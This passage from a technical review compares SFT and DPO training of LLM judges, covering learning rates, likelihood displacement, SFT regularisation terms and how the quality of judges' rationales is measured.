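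This could explain part of RISE-Judge's gain, because Yu and colleagues reserved the harder questions for the DPO stage. It doesn't explain the gap in *J4R*, where both judges trained on the same questions, including the unanimous ones. It also doesn't explain Con-J's main result if Ye and colleagues followed their published algorithm, which creates a hinted pair for every question.

The judge trained without hints is more informative about the effect of question selection. It learned only from sampled pairs, so it saw only questions that had drawn both correct and incorrect judgments. It still beat the SFT judge by 6.7 points on creative writing, 13.2 on maths and 4.7 on code, and on maths it probably had far fewer examples. Either the contrast within pairs helped, or the selection of questions did, or the hinted judgments in the SFT data did harm. Running SFT on the correct judgments from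 those same pairs would have narrowed this down.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested a related idea by sorting the questions in each batch from easy to hard, according to how many of the four judgments were correct. Sorting made a negligible difference on pairwise tests but a large difference on finding wrong steps in solutions. However, they only reordered the questions and did not remove the easy ones.

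### Learning rates and the number of updates

The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model's parameters. In *J4R*, the peak rate was 10 millionths for SFT and 0.5 millionths for DPO. Xu and colleagues used common settings for each method and don't report tuning them.

A learning rate is hard to interpret without the number of updates. Adam-type optimisers, which are standard for language models, rescale each update so that a parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at most, regardless of the size of the loss. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is therefore an approximate limit on how far any parameter can move. The table gives this limit for runs that use SFT or DPO, with rates and limits in millionths. Where the rate decays to zero along a cosine curve, its average is half the peak.

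| Training run | Peak rate | Updates | Limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B with DPO | 0.5 | 156 | 39 |
| CompassJudger-7B with SFT | 10 | 156 | 780 |
| Con-J on maths | 0.5 | 2,667 | 667 |
| FARE-8B with SFT | 1 (constant) | up to 19,500 | up to 19,500 |

These figures assume that Con-J went through its 64,000 maths pairs once and that FARE-8B used all its data. They are upper limits on how far a parameter can move. If successive updates push a parameter in different directions, it will end up much closer to where it started.

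The first two rows suggest that DPO may have left CompassJudger-7B's score almost unchanged in *J4R* because it hardly trained the judge, whatever the merits of the rejected judgments. SFT could change the judge 20 times as much as DPO could. The DPO judge could also change only a seventeenth as much as Con-J could.

The opposite worry, raised earlier, is that training changed Con-J's SFT judge too little. If that judge had the same peak learning rate (0.5 millionths) and batch size (24) that Ye and colleagues give for Con-J, and saw as many examples, its limit would also be 667. The limit for the CompassJudger SFT run was similar, at 780, and that run changed the judge enough to lower its JudgeBench score by 6.3 points.

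A low learning rate alone wouldn't show that the SFT judge was undertrained, since FARE trained successfully at a rate only twice as high. But FARE-8B had up to seven times as many updates, and a rate that suits DPO may still be a poor one for SFT over 2,667 updates. We can't tell whether the SFT judge was undertrained without a search over learning rates or the judge's accuracy on its training questions.

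### Who wrote the judgments

A run in the FARE project helps to check whether the teacher's unfamiliar writing was the problem in *J4R*, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues had the finished FARE-20B judge 15,000 pairs of programs, then trained it further on its own correct judgments. The peak learning rate was again 10 millionths. Three passes with a batch size of 256 gave at most 176 updates, and so a movement limit of 880.

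These settings are almost the same as those of the CompassJudger SFT run, which also started from an existing judge, but this time SFT helped. Consistent accuracy was 10.5 points higher than FARE-20B's on the hardest part of a code-judging benchmark, where the judge assesses test cases.

This is good evidence against two simple explanations of the failure in *J4R*: that SFT always harms an existing judge, and that the learning rate was so high it would harm any judge. The most interesting remaining difference is the source of the judgments. But FARE-20B is also a larger model of a different design, and the programs it trained on resemble the test programs more closely than a mixture of maths and logic problems resembles JudgeBench.

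The teacher's writing style could also explain why DPO scores higher than SFT, even if the rejected judgments teach the judge nothing about the task. SFT trains the judge to copy the teacher's style. DPO does this much less when one teacher wrote both judgments in a pair, because the style is largely the same in both. If copying the style makes the judge worse, the rejected judgments would cause the difference in scores, but only by protecting the judge from that style. A developer who trained the judge on its own judgments wouldn't need this protection.

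In Con-J, the SFT judge trained on its own model's judgments, with the possible exception of the hinted ones, and still gained almost nothing. The source of the judgments therefore can't fully explain the advantage of training on pairs.

### The strength of the starting model

The largest published gain from pairs came from an untrained model and the smallest from an existing judge, and the starting model can change the effect of training by itself. Xu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning method to CompassJudger-7B and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model with no judge training:

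| | CompassJudger-7B | | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Before | After | Before | After |
| JudgeBench | 49.14 | 56.86 | 38.86 | 52.29 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 37.69 | 45.04 | 30.21 | 41.74 |
| Helpfulness and safety (HHH) | 83.26 | 77.83 | 72.40 | 76.47 |
| Long answers to open questions (LFQA) | 70.00 | 67.69 | 50.77 | 62.69 |
| Summaries (InstruSum) | 64.23 | 66.91 | 51.82 | 60.83 |

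The chat model improved more than the existing judge on both reasoning benchmarks. It also improved on the other three tests, which the training data didn't cover, while the existing judge got worse on two of them. A model that hasn't been trained to judge can learn general judging skills from almost any reasonable data, but an existing judge already has those skills and can lose some.

With the same method and questions, one starting model gained 11.9 points on LFQA and the other lost 2.3. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between SFT and DPO. Comparing Con-J's gain from an untrained model with the DPO result for CompassJudger-7B therefore can't show that pairs work for one kind of data and fail for another, because the starting models also differ. *J4R* ran SFT and DPO only from CompassJudger-7B, so we don't know whether either would have helped the chat model.

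The starting model doesn't always matter this much. RISE-Judge's DPO stage added about 5 points both to a chat model and to a judge already trained with SFT. Strong general models can also be poor starting points. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B "over-trained", so they trained FARE-8B from the base version instead.

### Incorrect answers in mathematical training

Researchers who train models to solve maths problems have isolated the effect of incorrect examples more carefully than researchers who train judges. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on problems with known answers. In every round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. The methods differed in what they did with the wrong ones:

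- **RAFT** discards them and trains on the correct solutions with SFT. RAFT++ adds two corrections for the fact that the model changes between sampling and training.
- **Iterative DPO** pairs them with correct solutions.
- **Reinforce** gives each correct solution a reward of +1 and each incorrect one −1, so it pushes the first kind up and the second kind down.
- **GRPO** compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem.
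- **Reinforce-Rej** is Reinforce without the problems on which all four solutions are right or all four are wrong.

The scores are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Uses incorrect solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | Not reported |
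| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Training on correct solutions alone produced 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model. Plain RAFT also beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points, the reverse of Con-J's result. Xiong and colleagues say they tuned every method to its best performance, though they ran DPO with different software.

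The choice of training problems also explains why some methods that use incorrect solutions do better than others. Removing problems where all four solutions were wrong greatly improved Reinforce, while removing those where all four were right didn't help much. GRPO removes both kinds automatically, because when all four rewards are equal, each equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

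SFT on correct judgments never trains on questions where every judgment is wrong, so it already avoids the harmful kind. It does train on questions where every judgment is right, which DPO drops, but these made little difference in maths. If the same holds for judges, the selection of questions explains little of DPO's advantage.

Incorrect solutions did seem to help in one way, by keeping the model's outputs varied. RAFT++ learnt faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 rounds and ended slightly behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, had fallen quickly, and Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped finding new ways to solve problems. When they changed a setting to keep entropy up, RAFT++ did better in the later rounds. Variety helps in this way only when the model samples new solutions throughout training. Con-J and SFR-Judge learnt from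 a fixed set of judgments, so variety during training can't explain their gains.

Other work on reasoning rates incorrect examples more highly, including *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do, which fits SFR-Judge's better results with incorrect judgments from the stronger model. It also cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that training directly on incorrect reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Xiong and colleagues suspect that marking a whole solution as wrong because of its final answer is too coarse to make good use of the solution.

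### Two verdicts instead of many answers

It is unclear how far this applies to judges, because a maths problem has many possible answers, while a pairwise comparison usually has only two possible verdicts.

Judges therefore rarely fail a question on every attempt. If a model has the same chance $p$ of being right on every question, four samples are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^4$. The untrained Llama model, at 13.1% accuracy, would fail all four attempts on 57% of the problems, while Con-J's starting model, at 63.4%, would do so on 1.8%. Both figures are too low because real questions vary in difficulty, but the contrast is clear. The filter that mattered most in maths would remove much less from a judge's data, and some of the questions it removed would be mislabelled.

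Correct examples are also less reliable in judging than in maths, because of the lucky guesses discussed earlier. Training on correct examples alone mostly reinforces sound reasoning in maths, but in judging it also reinforces the poor reasoning that accompanies lucky guesses, so it may work better in maths. A rejected judgment with the same poor reasoning and the opposite verdict would cancel some of that reinforcement.

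But the same fact limits what a judge can learn from a rejected judgment. If both judgments in a pair are guesses, neither text shows why the right answer is better, and the judge can learn only the verdict, which the label already supplied. In maths, by contrast, a wrong solution usually contains an actual mistake. The maths results could therefore understate or overstate the value of rejected judgments, and we can find out which only by running an experiment on judges.

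### An experiment that would separate the causes

Such an experiment would vary each of the competing causes independently, with every combination of the following choices:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Use of judgments | SFT on one correct judgment per question; SFT on two correct judgments; SFT on one correct and one incorrect judgment, each with a label saying which it is; DPO on the same correct and incorrect judgments |
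| Questions | Only those with mixed outcomes; an equal number, half of them unanimous |
| Author | The model in training; a larger teacher |
| Starting model | An untrained chat model; a judge already trained from that chat model |

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 conditions. The two middle settings in the first row are the important controls. One trains SFT on two correct judgments, which provides as much text as DPO uses but without the mistakes. The other trains SFT on labelled correct and incorrect judgments, so the training data includes the mistakes but the method doesn't use DPO's loss. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* mentions earlier work that similarly marks incorrect reasoning with a prefix. When people use the judge, they would add the label for a correct judgment to the prompt.

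Every condition needs its own learning rate, chosen on a separate set of questions. Trying four rates per condition takes 128 runs, and repeating each condition's best rate twice with new random seeds takes 64 more. A large laboratory could afford this for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The teacher may give both right and wrong verdicts on a question when the student does not, so the mixed set should include only questions on which every model involved gave both. Questions with unanimous verdicts can't supply ordinary pairs, but the experimenters could train on bare verdicts for those questions, as in *J4R*. They should leave out hints, which change the text as well as the selection.

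The test set should also be larger than the existing ones. If exactly one of two judges is correct on 20% of the 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 points, so the test could miss a real effect of 2 points. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error would be 0.45 points. The experimenters should report ordinary accuracy and consistency separately, because SFT's loss in *J4R* was mostly a loss of consistency.

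Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If the cause is | Then |
|---|---|
| The contrast between judgments | DPO beats all three versions of SFT in most conditions, at each one's best rate |
| The text of the mistakes | SFT with labelled mistakes comes close to DPO |
| The amount of text | SFT on two correct judgments comes close to DPO |
| Selection of questions | SFT does much better on mixed questions than on the half-unanimous set, and comes close to DPO there |
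| Learning rates | The gap between DPO and SFT is large at a shared rate and small at each one's best rate |
| The teacher's writing | DPO's advantage appears only with the teacher's judgments |
| The starting model | DPO's advantage appears only with the untrained model |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, which is the reason to run every combination instead of changing one factor at a time. A smaller follow-up could test the effect of having only two verdicts by asking the judge to pick the best of five answers. Random guesses would then be right 20% of the time instead of 50%. If correct judgments alone are insufficient because some are lucky guesses, DPO's advantage should shrink.

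## How training on pairs can damage a judge, and what the added imitation term does

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the correct judgment becomes less likely, as long as the incorrect judgment loses more. The table repeats the invented log-probabilities for the soldiers problem and adds a second way training could have gone, again with $\beta$ = 0.1:

| | Correct judgment | Incorrect judgment | Margin | DPO loss |
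|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Trained model, correct judgment up | −40 | −43 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Trained model, both judgments down | −45 | −50 | 7 | 0.403 |

The last model has the lowest DPO loss of the three, although it is only a twentieth as likely as the reference model to write the correct judgment. Its SFT loss would have risen from 42 to 45.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue.

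When the probability of the correct judgment falls, other outputs must gain what it loses, because all the probabilities add up to 1. This damages the judge if the probability goes to wrong verdicts or to text with no verdict, but not if it goes to the right verdict in different words.

### How one update lowers both judgments

Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$, so a small step changes the correct judgment's log-probability in proportion to

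$$\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. If the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, the correct judgment becomes less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling "gradient entanglement" and proves, in simplified settings, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens.

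The toy judge from earlier can't show displacement, because its template number $s$ contributes equally to both judgments and cancels. Suppose instead that the incorrect judgment is longer and depends twice as strongly on $s$. Raising $s$ by one small unit adds 1 to the correct judgment's log-probability and 2 to the incorrect one's, while raising $d$ adds 0.5 to the correct one's and takes 0.5 from the incorrect one's. The step is then

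$$(1,\ 0.5) - (2,\ -0.5) = (-1,\ 1)$$

The correct judgment changes by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the incorrect one by −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. Since $d$ went up, the judge is more likely to favour the right verdict. But $s$ went down, so it is less likely to write a usable judgment. Displacement can therefore occur even as judging improves, and a test that scores only outputs with a readable verdict would miss the harm.

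*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm also makes it easier to widen the margin by making the incorrect judgment less likely than by making the correct one more likely. Lowering the incorrect judgment's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 widens the margin by 2.3, while raising the correct judgment's probability by the same amount, from 0.10 to 0.19, widens it by only 0.64.

Displacement may not appear early in training. In a training run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred output's probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected output's fell throughout. A developer who checked only the early part of such a run would miss the displacement.

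### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues studied the simplest possible case, in which each response is a single token. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask the model whether it agrees. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

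| Model | Preferred and rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also several forms of "Yes" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

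To compute a token's logit, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and takes its inner product with another list stored for that token, the token's unembedding. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, whether or not the token appeared in the training pair.

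Suppose each word's unembedding has two numbers, the first of which measures how negative the word is. "No" is at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, −1) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), so the logits change by 0 for "No", −5 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". If the model began with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, it ends at about 24%, 0.02% and 76%. The subtraction removes what the two negative words have in common, and the remaining direction favours "Yes".

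Verdict-only pairs also differ in one token, so this account applies to them directly. But in a pairwise task without ties, if the correct verdict is "2", the only opposite verdict is "1", and training lowers the probability of "1" because it is the rejected token. Any probability that "2" loses would have to go to another spelling of "2", which is harmless, or to an answer outside the permitted format. Published results show no sign of serious damage. Verdict-only pairs helped SFR-Judge-8B considerably, and the version of Con-J trained only on verdicts scored 72.6% on creative writing, 84.1% on maths and 71.0% on code. Both judges were trained with an SFT term, though, which may have protected them.

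Judges that give single ratings seem more vulnerable to this damage. If a model represented the scores 1 to 5 as points along a line, training it to prefer 4 over 5 would move it towards lower scores and raise the logit of 1 the most. Pairs that prefer 4 over 3 would move it towards higher scores, so a balanced training set should limit the harm. This is a prediction from the theory, which Razin and colleagues did not test on judges.

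In an experiment with longer responses, two chat models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and for over 70% of the requests both were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the data always preferred the refusal when only one of the two responses was a refusal.

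Contrastive pairs of judgments are safer in this respect because the two verdicts always disagree. The nearest equivalent to two refusals is a pair whose judgments reach the same verdict and differ only in the quality of their reasons. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge scheme can produce such pairs because it ranks judgments without comparing them with a label.

### Nearly identical pairs and long rationales

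Razin and colleagues report an older explanation from *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other.

The gradients derived earlier show how this could happen when the two texts differ in a single token, because the pushes on the shared words after that token may not cancel. Suppose the correct judgment is "answer 1 has logical errors" and the rejected one names answer 2 instead. Suppose also that the model gives the word "logical" a probability of 0.8 in the correct judgment and 0.5 in the rejected one, where the claim is false. DPO pushes the word up by 0.2 in the correct judgment and down by 0.5 in the rejected one. If the same parameters control both, the net push is −0.3, and the word becomes less likely even in the correct judgment.

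On balance, training lowers the probability of the continuation whenever the model gives it a higher probability in the correct judgment than in the incorrect one. Such pairs can therefore do more damage to a model that is already good at the task.

This mechanism hardly affects verdict-only pairs, where nothing follows the verdict except perhaps a closing bracket. It applies to long judgments that are identical except for swapped answer numbers. But Con-J and SFR-Judge both sample their judgments independently, so the two rationales in a pair soon diverge.

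For these, Razin and colleagues offer a different measure of similarity. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces while reading the preferred text, and $H^-$ the sum for the rejected text. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement above, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred text's probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 chatbot pairs chosen by score. The groups' ranking by score perfectly matched their ranking by severity of displacement, and in the low-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance had almost no predictive value. That is evidence against using edit distance as a general guide, but ordinary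 chatbot data probably contains few pairs that differ in only one token, so the result is weak evidence about the case that the gradient argument covers.

For judges, the most useful consequence concerns length. In current models, almost all hidden embeddings have positive inner products with each other. If they all had the same inner product $c$, a preferred judgment of $T^+$ tokens and a rejected one of $T^-$ tokens would have a score of

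$$c\,T^+(T^- - T^+)$$

If the correct judgment has 200 tokens, the score is −10,000$c$ when the incorrect judgment has 150 tokens and +62,400$c$ when it has 512. Pairs with a long incorrect judgment should therefore cause the most displacement.

### Con-J without the SFT term

Ye and colleagues trained a version of Con-J with DPO alone. They also measured the implicit reward of the correct judgments on the test questions, which is $\beta$ times the change in their log-probability since the start of training:

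| | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone (accuracy, %) | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO alone (accuracy, %) | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| DPO with the SFT term (accuracy, %) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Implicit reward of correct judgments, DPO alone | −0.73 | −2.37 | −0.46 |

DPO alone beat SFT by 17.6, 17.1 and 6.8 points, so most of Con-J's advantage comes from the pairs rather than the added term. The term made a difference only in maths, where the reward had fallen furthest. Ye and colleagues conclude that the term stabilises training by keeping the correct judgments from becoming less likely.

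But the correct judgments became less likely in all three subjects, and in two of them accuracy didn't suffer. There is a simple reason to expect a fall. Suppose the starting model wrote the test judgments itself. Let $P_0$ and $P_\theta$ be the chances that the starting model and the trained model judge a question correctly, and let $q_0$ and $q_\theta$ be the distributions of their wording when they do. The average change in the log-probability of the correct judgments is

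$$\log\frac{P_\theta}{P_0} - \text{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, q_\theta)$$

If the judge starts at 63.4% accuracy, the first part can't exceed 0.46, even if the judge becomes perfect. The second part subtracts something for every change in wording. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the average reward can't rise above about 0.05, but it can fall without limit. A judge that learns from its own judgments will therefore almost inevitably have a negative reward on new questions, and that reward mainly measures how much the wording has changed.

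Ye and colleagues don't give their value of $\beta$. If it was 0.1, a reward of −2.37 means that the log-probability of the correct maths judgments fell by 23.7. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, that makes each token about 11% less likely. This is a substantial change of style, but we can't tell from it whether the judge made more wrong choices, wrote more unusable outputs or did worse by chance.

### How much weight to give the term

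The published weights for the SFT loss look very different. Con-J multiplies the loss by one millionth. Wang and colleagues add theirs at full weight, but first divide it by the total number of tokens in the judgment and the input.

That division matters a great deal. For a judgment of 200 tokens and an input of 1,000, it multiplies the log-probability by 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. DPO's own multiplier is $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta m))$, which starts at 0.05 when $\beta$ = 0.1. The table compares the two recipes on that assumption, taking Con-J's formula at face value:

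| | Con-J | SFR-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the correct judgment's log-probability | 0.000001 | about 0.0008 |
| DPO's initial multiplier relative to it | 50,000 times as large | 60 times as large |
| Margin at which the two become equal | 115 | 48 |

Wang and colleagues' "full" weight is therefore modest, and the two recipes differ by a factor of about 800, not a million. In both, the SFT term has the most influence late in training, on pairs that the judge already separates widely and that DPO almost no longer affects.

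The comparison makes the SFT term look weaker than it is, because DPO's pushes on the shared template mostly cancel while the SFT term's pushes add up. Even so, it is hard to see how a term 50,000 times smaller could raise maths accuracy by 3.7 points. Perhaps the training software scaled the loss differently from the formula in the paper, or the gap may be largely due to chance differences between the two training runs, which a significance test on the questions can't detect. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would help settle this.

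The two groups had different reasons for their choices. Ye and colleagues tracked the reward of the correct judgments during training and chose the smallest weight that kept it roughly steady, because they were worried about the fixed template. Wang and colleagues consider their correct judgments nearly ideal, so they want to make them more likely in absolute terms. They argue that DPO by itself suits cases where the preferred output is merely the better of two.

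Con-J's choice risks leaving displacement unchecked, while SFR-Judge's risks teaching the judge to copy everything in its correct judgments, including faulty reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the teacher's rationales supported its verdicts, though they later found that the trained judges' critiques were mostly factual. Their ablation doesn't include a judge trained with DPO alone, so it can't show what the SFT term contributed. Atla's results suggest that the term helps with ratings, if the combined loss took the form it appears to have taken.

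Filtering the training pairs can also provide protection. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the SFT term did. For a judge, the same filter would discard most of the training data, and nobody has shown that the judge could learn enough from the remaining pairs.

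### Protecting only the uncertain tokens

Newer work tries to focus the SFT term on the tokens that need it. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract labelled records from text as JSON, the format Con-J uses for its judgments. Each pair contained a correct record and a copy with a realistic error, such as a label the model often confused with the right one. Most of the tokens were the same in both.

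They argue that DPO fails on such pairs in two ways. It spreads the training signal over brackets and field names, and it can widen the overall margin while making a rare but correct label less likely. Their method, TAB-PO, adds an SFT loss only on the correct tokens to which the model currently gives a probability below some threshold. They compared it with DPO and with DPOP, the variant from *Smaug*, which adds a penalty when the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The table shows the change from the SFT model's score (F1, which combines precision and recall, in points) at assigning broad labels to clinical communication, averaged over three runs:

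| Starting model | DPO | DPOP | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.32 | −0.23 | +5.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.25 | +0.33 | +3.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.29 | −0.06 | +1.28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.10 | −3.62 | +5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.70 | −1.55 | +4.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.37 | +3.42 | +6.57 |

In a comparison run by the group that designed TAB-PO, DPO made four of the six models worse, and DPOP did barely better than DPO. TAB-PO helped all six.

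The idea would address Ye and colleagues' worry about the template, because a trained judge predicts its field names with near certainty and the extra loss would not apply to them. It would work less well on rationales. A low-probability token in a JSON record is often a hard decision for the model, but in a rationale it may just be one of several good ways to phrase a sentence, and the loss would train the judge to copy that phrase. The method therefore seems better suited to verdict-only pairs.

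*TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism interventions, similarly constructs pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones. This conflicts with Razin and colleagues' advice to collect clearly distinct pairs. *DCRM* (2025) gives a reason to keep similar pairs, since it suggests that a model may learn best from a pair with many useful differences and few others. SFR-Judge's results fit this view, because incorrect judgments from the same teacher worked better than those from a weaker model. So the pairs that teach a model most about the verdict may also be among those most prone to displacement, which is a good reason to combine them with some form of SFT term.

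### Judgments that keep getting longer

Displacement may also explain why Con-J's judgments kept getting longer unless Ye and colleagues counted those cut off at the 512-token limit as incorrect. Every finished judgment, correct or incorrect, ends with the same tokens. If training makes those tokens less likely, the judge will keep writing. Suppose a judge writes sentences of 40 tokens and has a 20% chance of stopping after each one. About 7% of its judgments will run past 12 sentences, or 480 tokens, which is close to the limit. If the chance of stopping falls to 10%, about 28% will.

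Pairing a finished judgment with a truncated one makes the ending more likely again, but it has drawbacks. The truncated judgment may have been heading for the right verdict, and DPO lowers the probability of its sound reasoning along with the rest. It is also 512 tokens long, the maximum for a rejected judgment, and by the CHES calculation this length makes displacement worse. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit could hurt on tasks where the judge needs to reason at length. Their own data showed little sign of this, since rationales didn't improve accuracy there, but a judge of difficult proofs or long programs might well need a higher limit.

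### How beta limits the change

$\beta$ is the other main control on how far DPO changes a judge. The weight on each pair, $1 - \sigma(\beta m)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at a margin $m$ of about 3 when $\beta$ is 0.7, 22 when it is 0.1, and 220 when it is 0.01. With a low $\beta$, DPO therefore keeps trying to widen the margin on pairs that would get little weight at a higher $\beta$.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared token probabilities before and after DPO and found that most of the large changes were in a small share of tokens. That share grew as the constraint weakened (lower $\beta$). Token probabilities also generally fell, so a low $\beta$ probably leaves more room for displacement.

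For the $\beta$ sweep, Wang and colleagues built 12,500 training pairs, each with one factual and one non-factual answer, and had the 70-billion-parameter teacher judge them. About 80% of the resulting contrastive pairs had rationales and 20% had only verdicts. They then trained SFR-Judge-8B for three passes each with $\beta$ set to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01.

The lowest value gave the best score on the new task, measured on the 2,000 pairs of ContextualJudgeBench, and reduced general accuracy only slightly. If displacement occurred, it did little harm to the verdicts.

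The starting model mattered more than this small loss might suggest. Trained on the same data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached at most 45.2%, also with $\beta$ at 0.01, while SFR-Judge-8B reached 55.6%. SFR-Judge-8B's score is slightly above the 55.3% of OpenAI's o1, but with 2,000 pairs each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate the result.

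## Whether reasons, bias and usefulness improve with accuracy

Accuracy measures how often a judge picks the right answer, not whether its reasons are sound, whether irrelevant features of an answer sway it, or whether another model can safely train on its verdicts. Only three of the experiments below compare DPO with SFT on any of these qualities, and one of those trained on ordinary answers instead of judgments. The others mostly compare a trained judge with its starting model or with a scalar reward model, so they can show that a judge improved but not whether the rejected judgments were the cause.

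### Rationales and verdicts

Ye and colleagues also had human graders rate Con-J's rationales for correctness and for agreement with the verdict. Training raised average correctness from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5, while agreement fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3.

The rise in correctness may only reflect the rise in accuracy, because a rationale that defends the wrong answer will usually get a low mark. Suppose that rationales average 4 points when the verdict is right and 1.5 when it is wrong. If accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, the average mark rises by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, almost the whole gain that the graders found, even if the judge reasons no better than before on either right or wrong verdicts. A test for better reasoning would have to compare only the rationales for right verdicts, before and after training.

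Con-J was about as accurate when trained on verdicts without written reasons, so it doesn't seem to need the reasons to judge these answers well. A developer therefore can't infer from its accuracy that its reasons are good.

Wang and colleagues found that SFR-Judge's critiques were mostly factual. They evaluated the finished judges, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of the rejected judgments from that of the correct ones. A critique can also be factual but useless. For example, a judge of the soldiers problem could truthfully write that both answers show their working and state a result in metres, without mentioning the subtraction that determines which answer is correct.

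### Choosing pairs by the quality of the reasons

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to train the reasons directly. Their method, DeCert, treats a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to justify the verdict. It gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
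- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. A separate model lists up to six such issues from the question and answers, without seeing any judgment, and each claim can earn credit for only one of them.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The last score works by assuming the worst about anything the rationale leaves out. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to 1. On each criterion, the comparison can range from −1, where the answer the judge rejected is better, to +1, where the answer it chose is better. Let $L_k$ be the lowest value that the verified claims allow. The published formula then simplifies to

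$$S_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1 + \sum_k w_k L_k}{2}$$

For science and maths questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for the soldiers problem establishes that answer 2 wins on correctness and that the answers tie on following instructions, but omits the other two criteria. The sum is 0.40 + 0 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, which gives a score of 0.525. If the rationale also stated and supported ties on completeness and clarity, the score would be 0.70. A judge therefore scores higher for listing ties, even though the prompt allows it to leave out criteria that don't separate the answers.

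The overall quality $Q$ is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them makes $Q$ zero. To rank judgments, Sun and colleagues combine it with the verdict:

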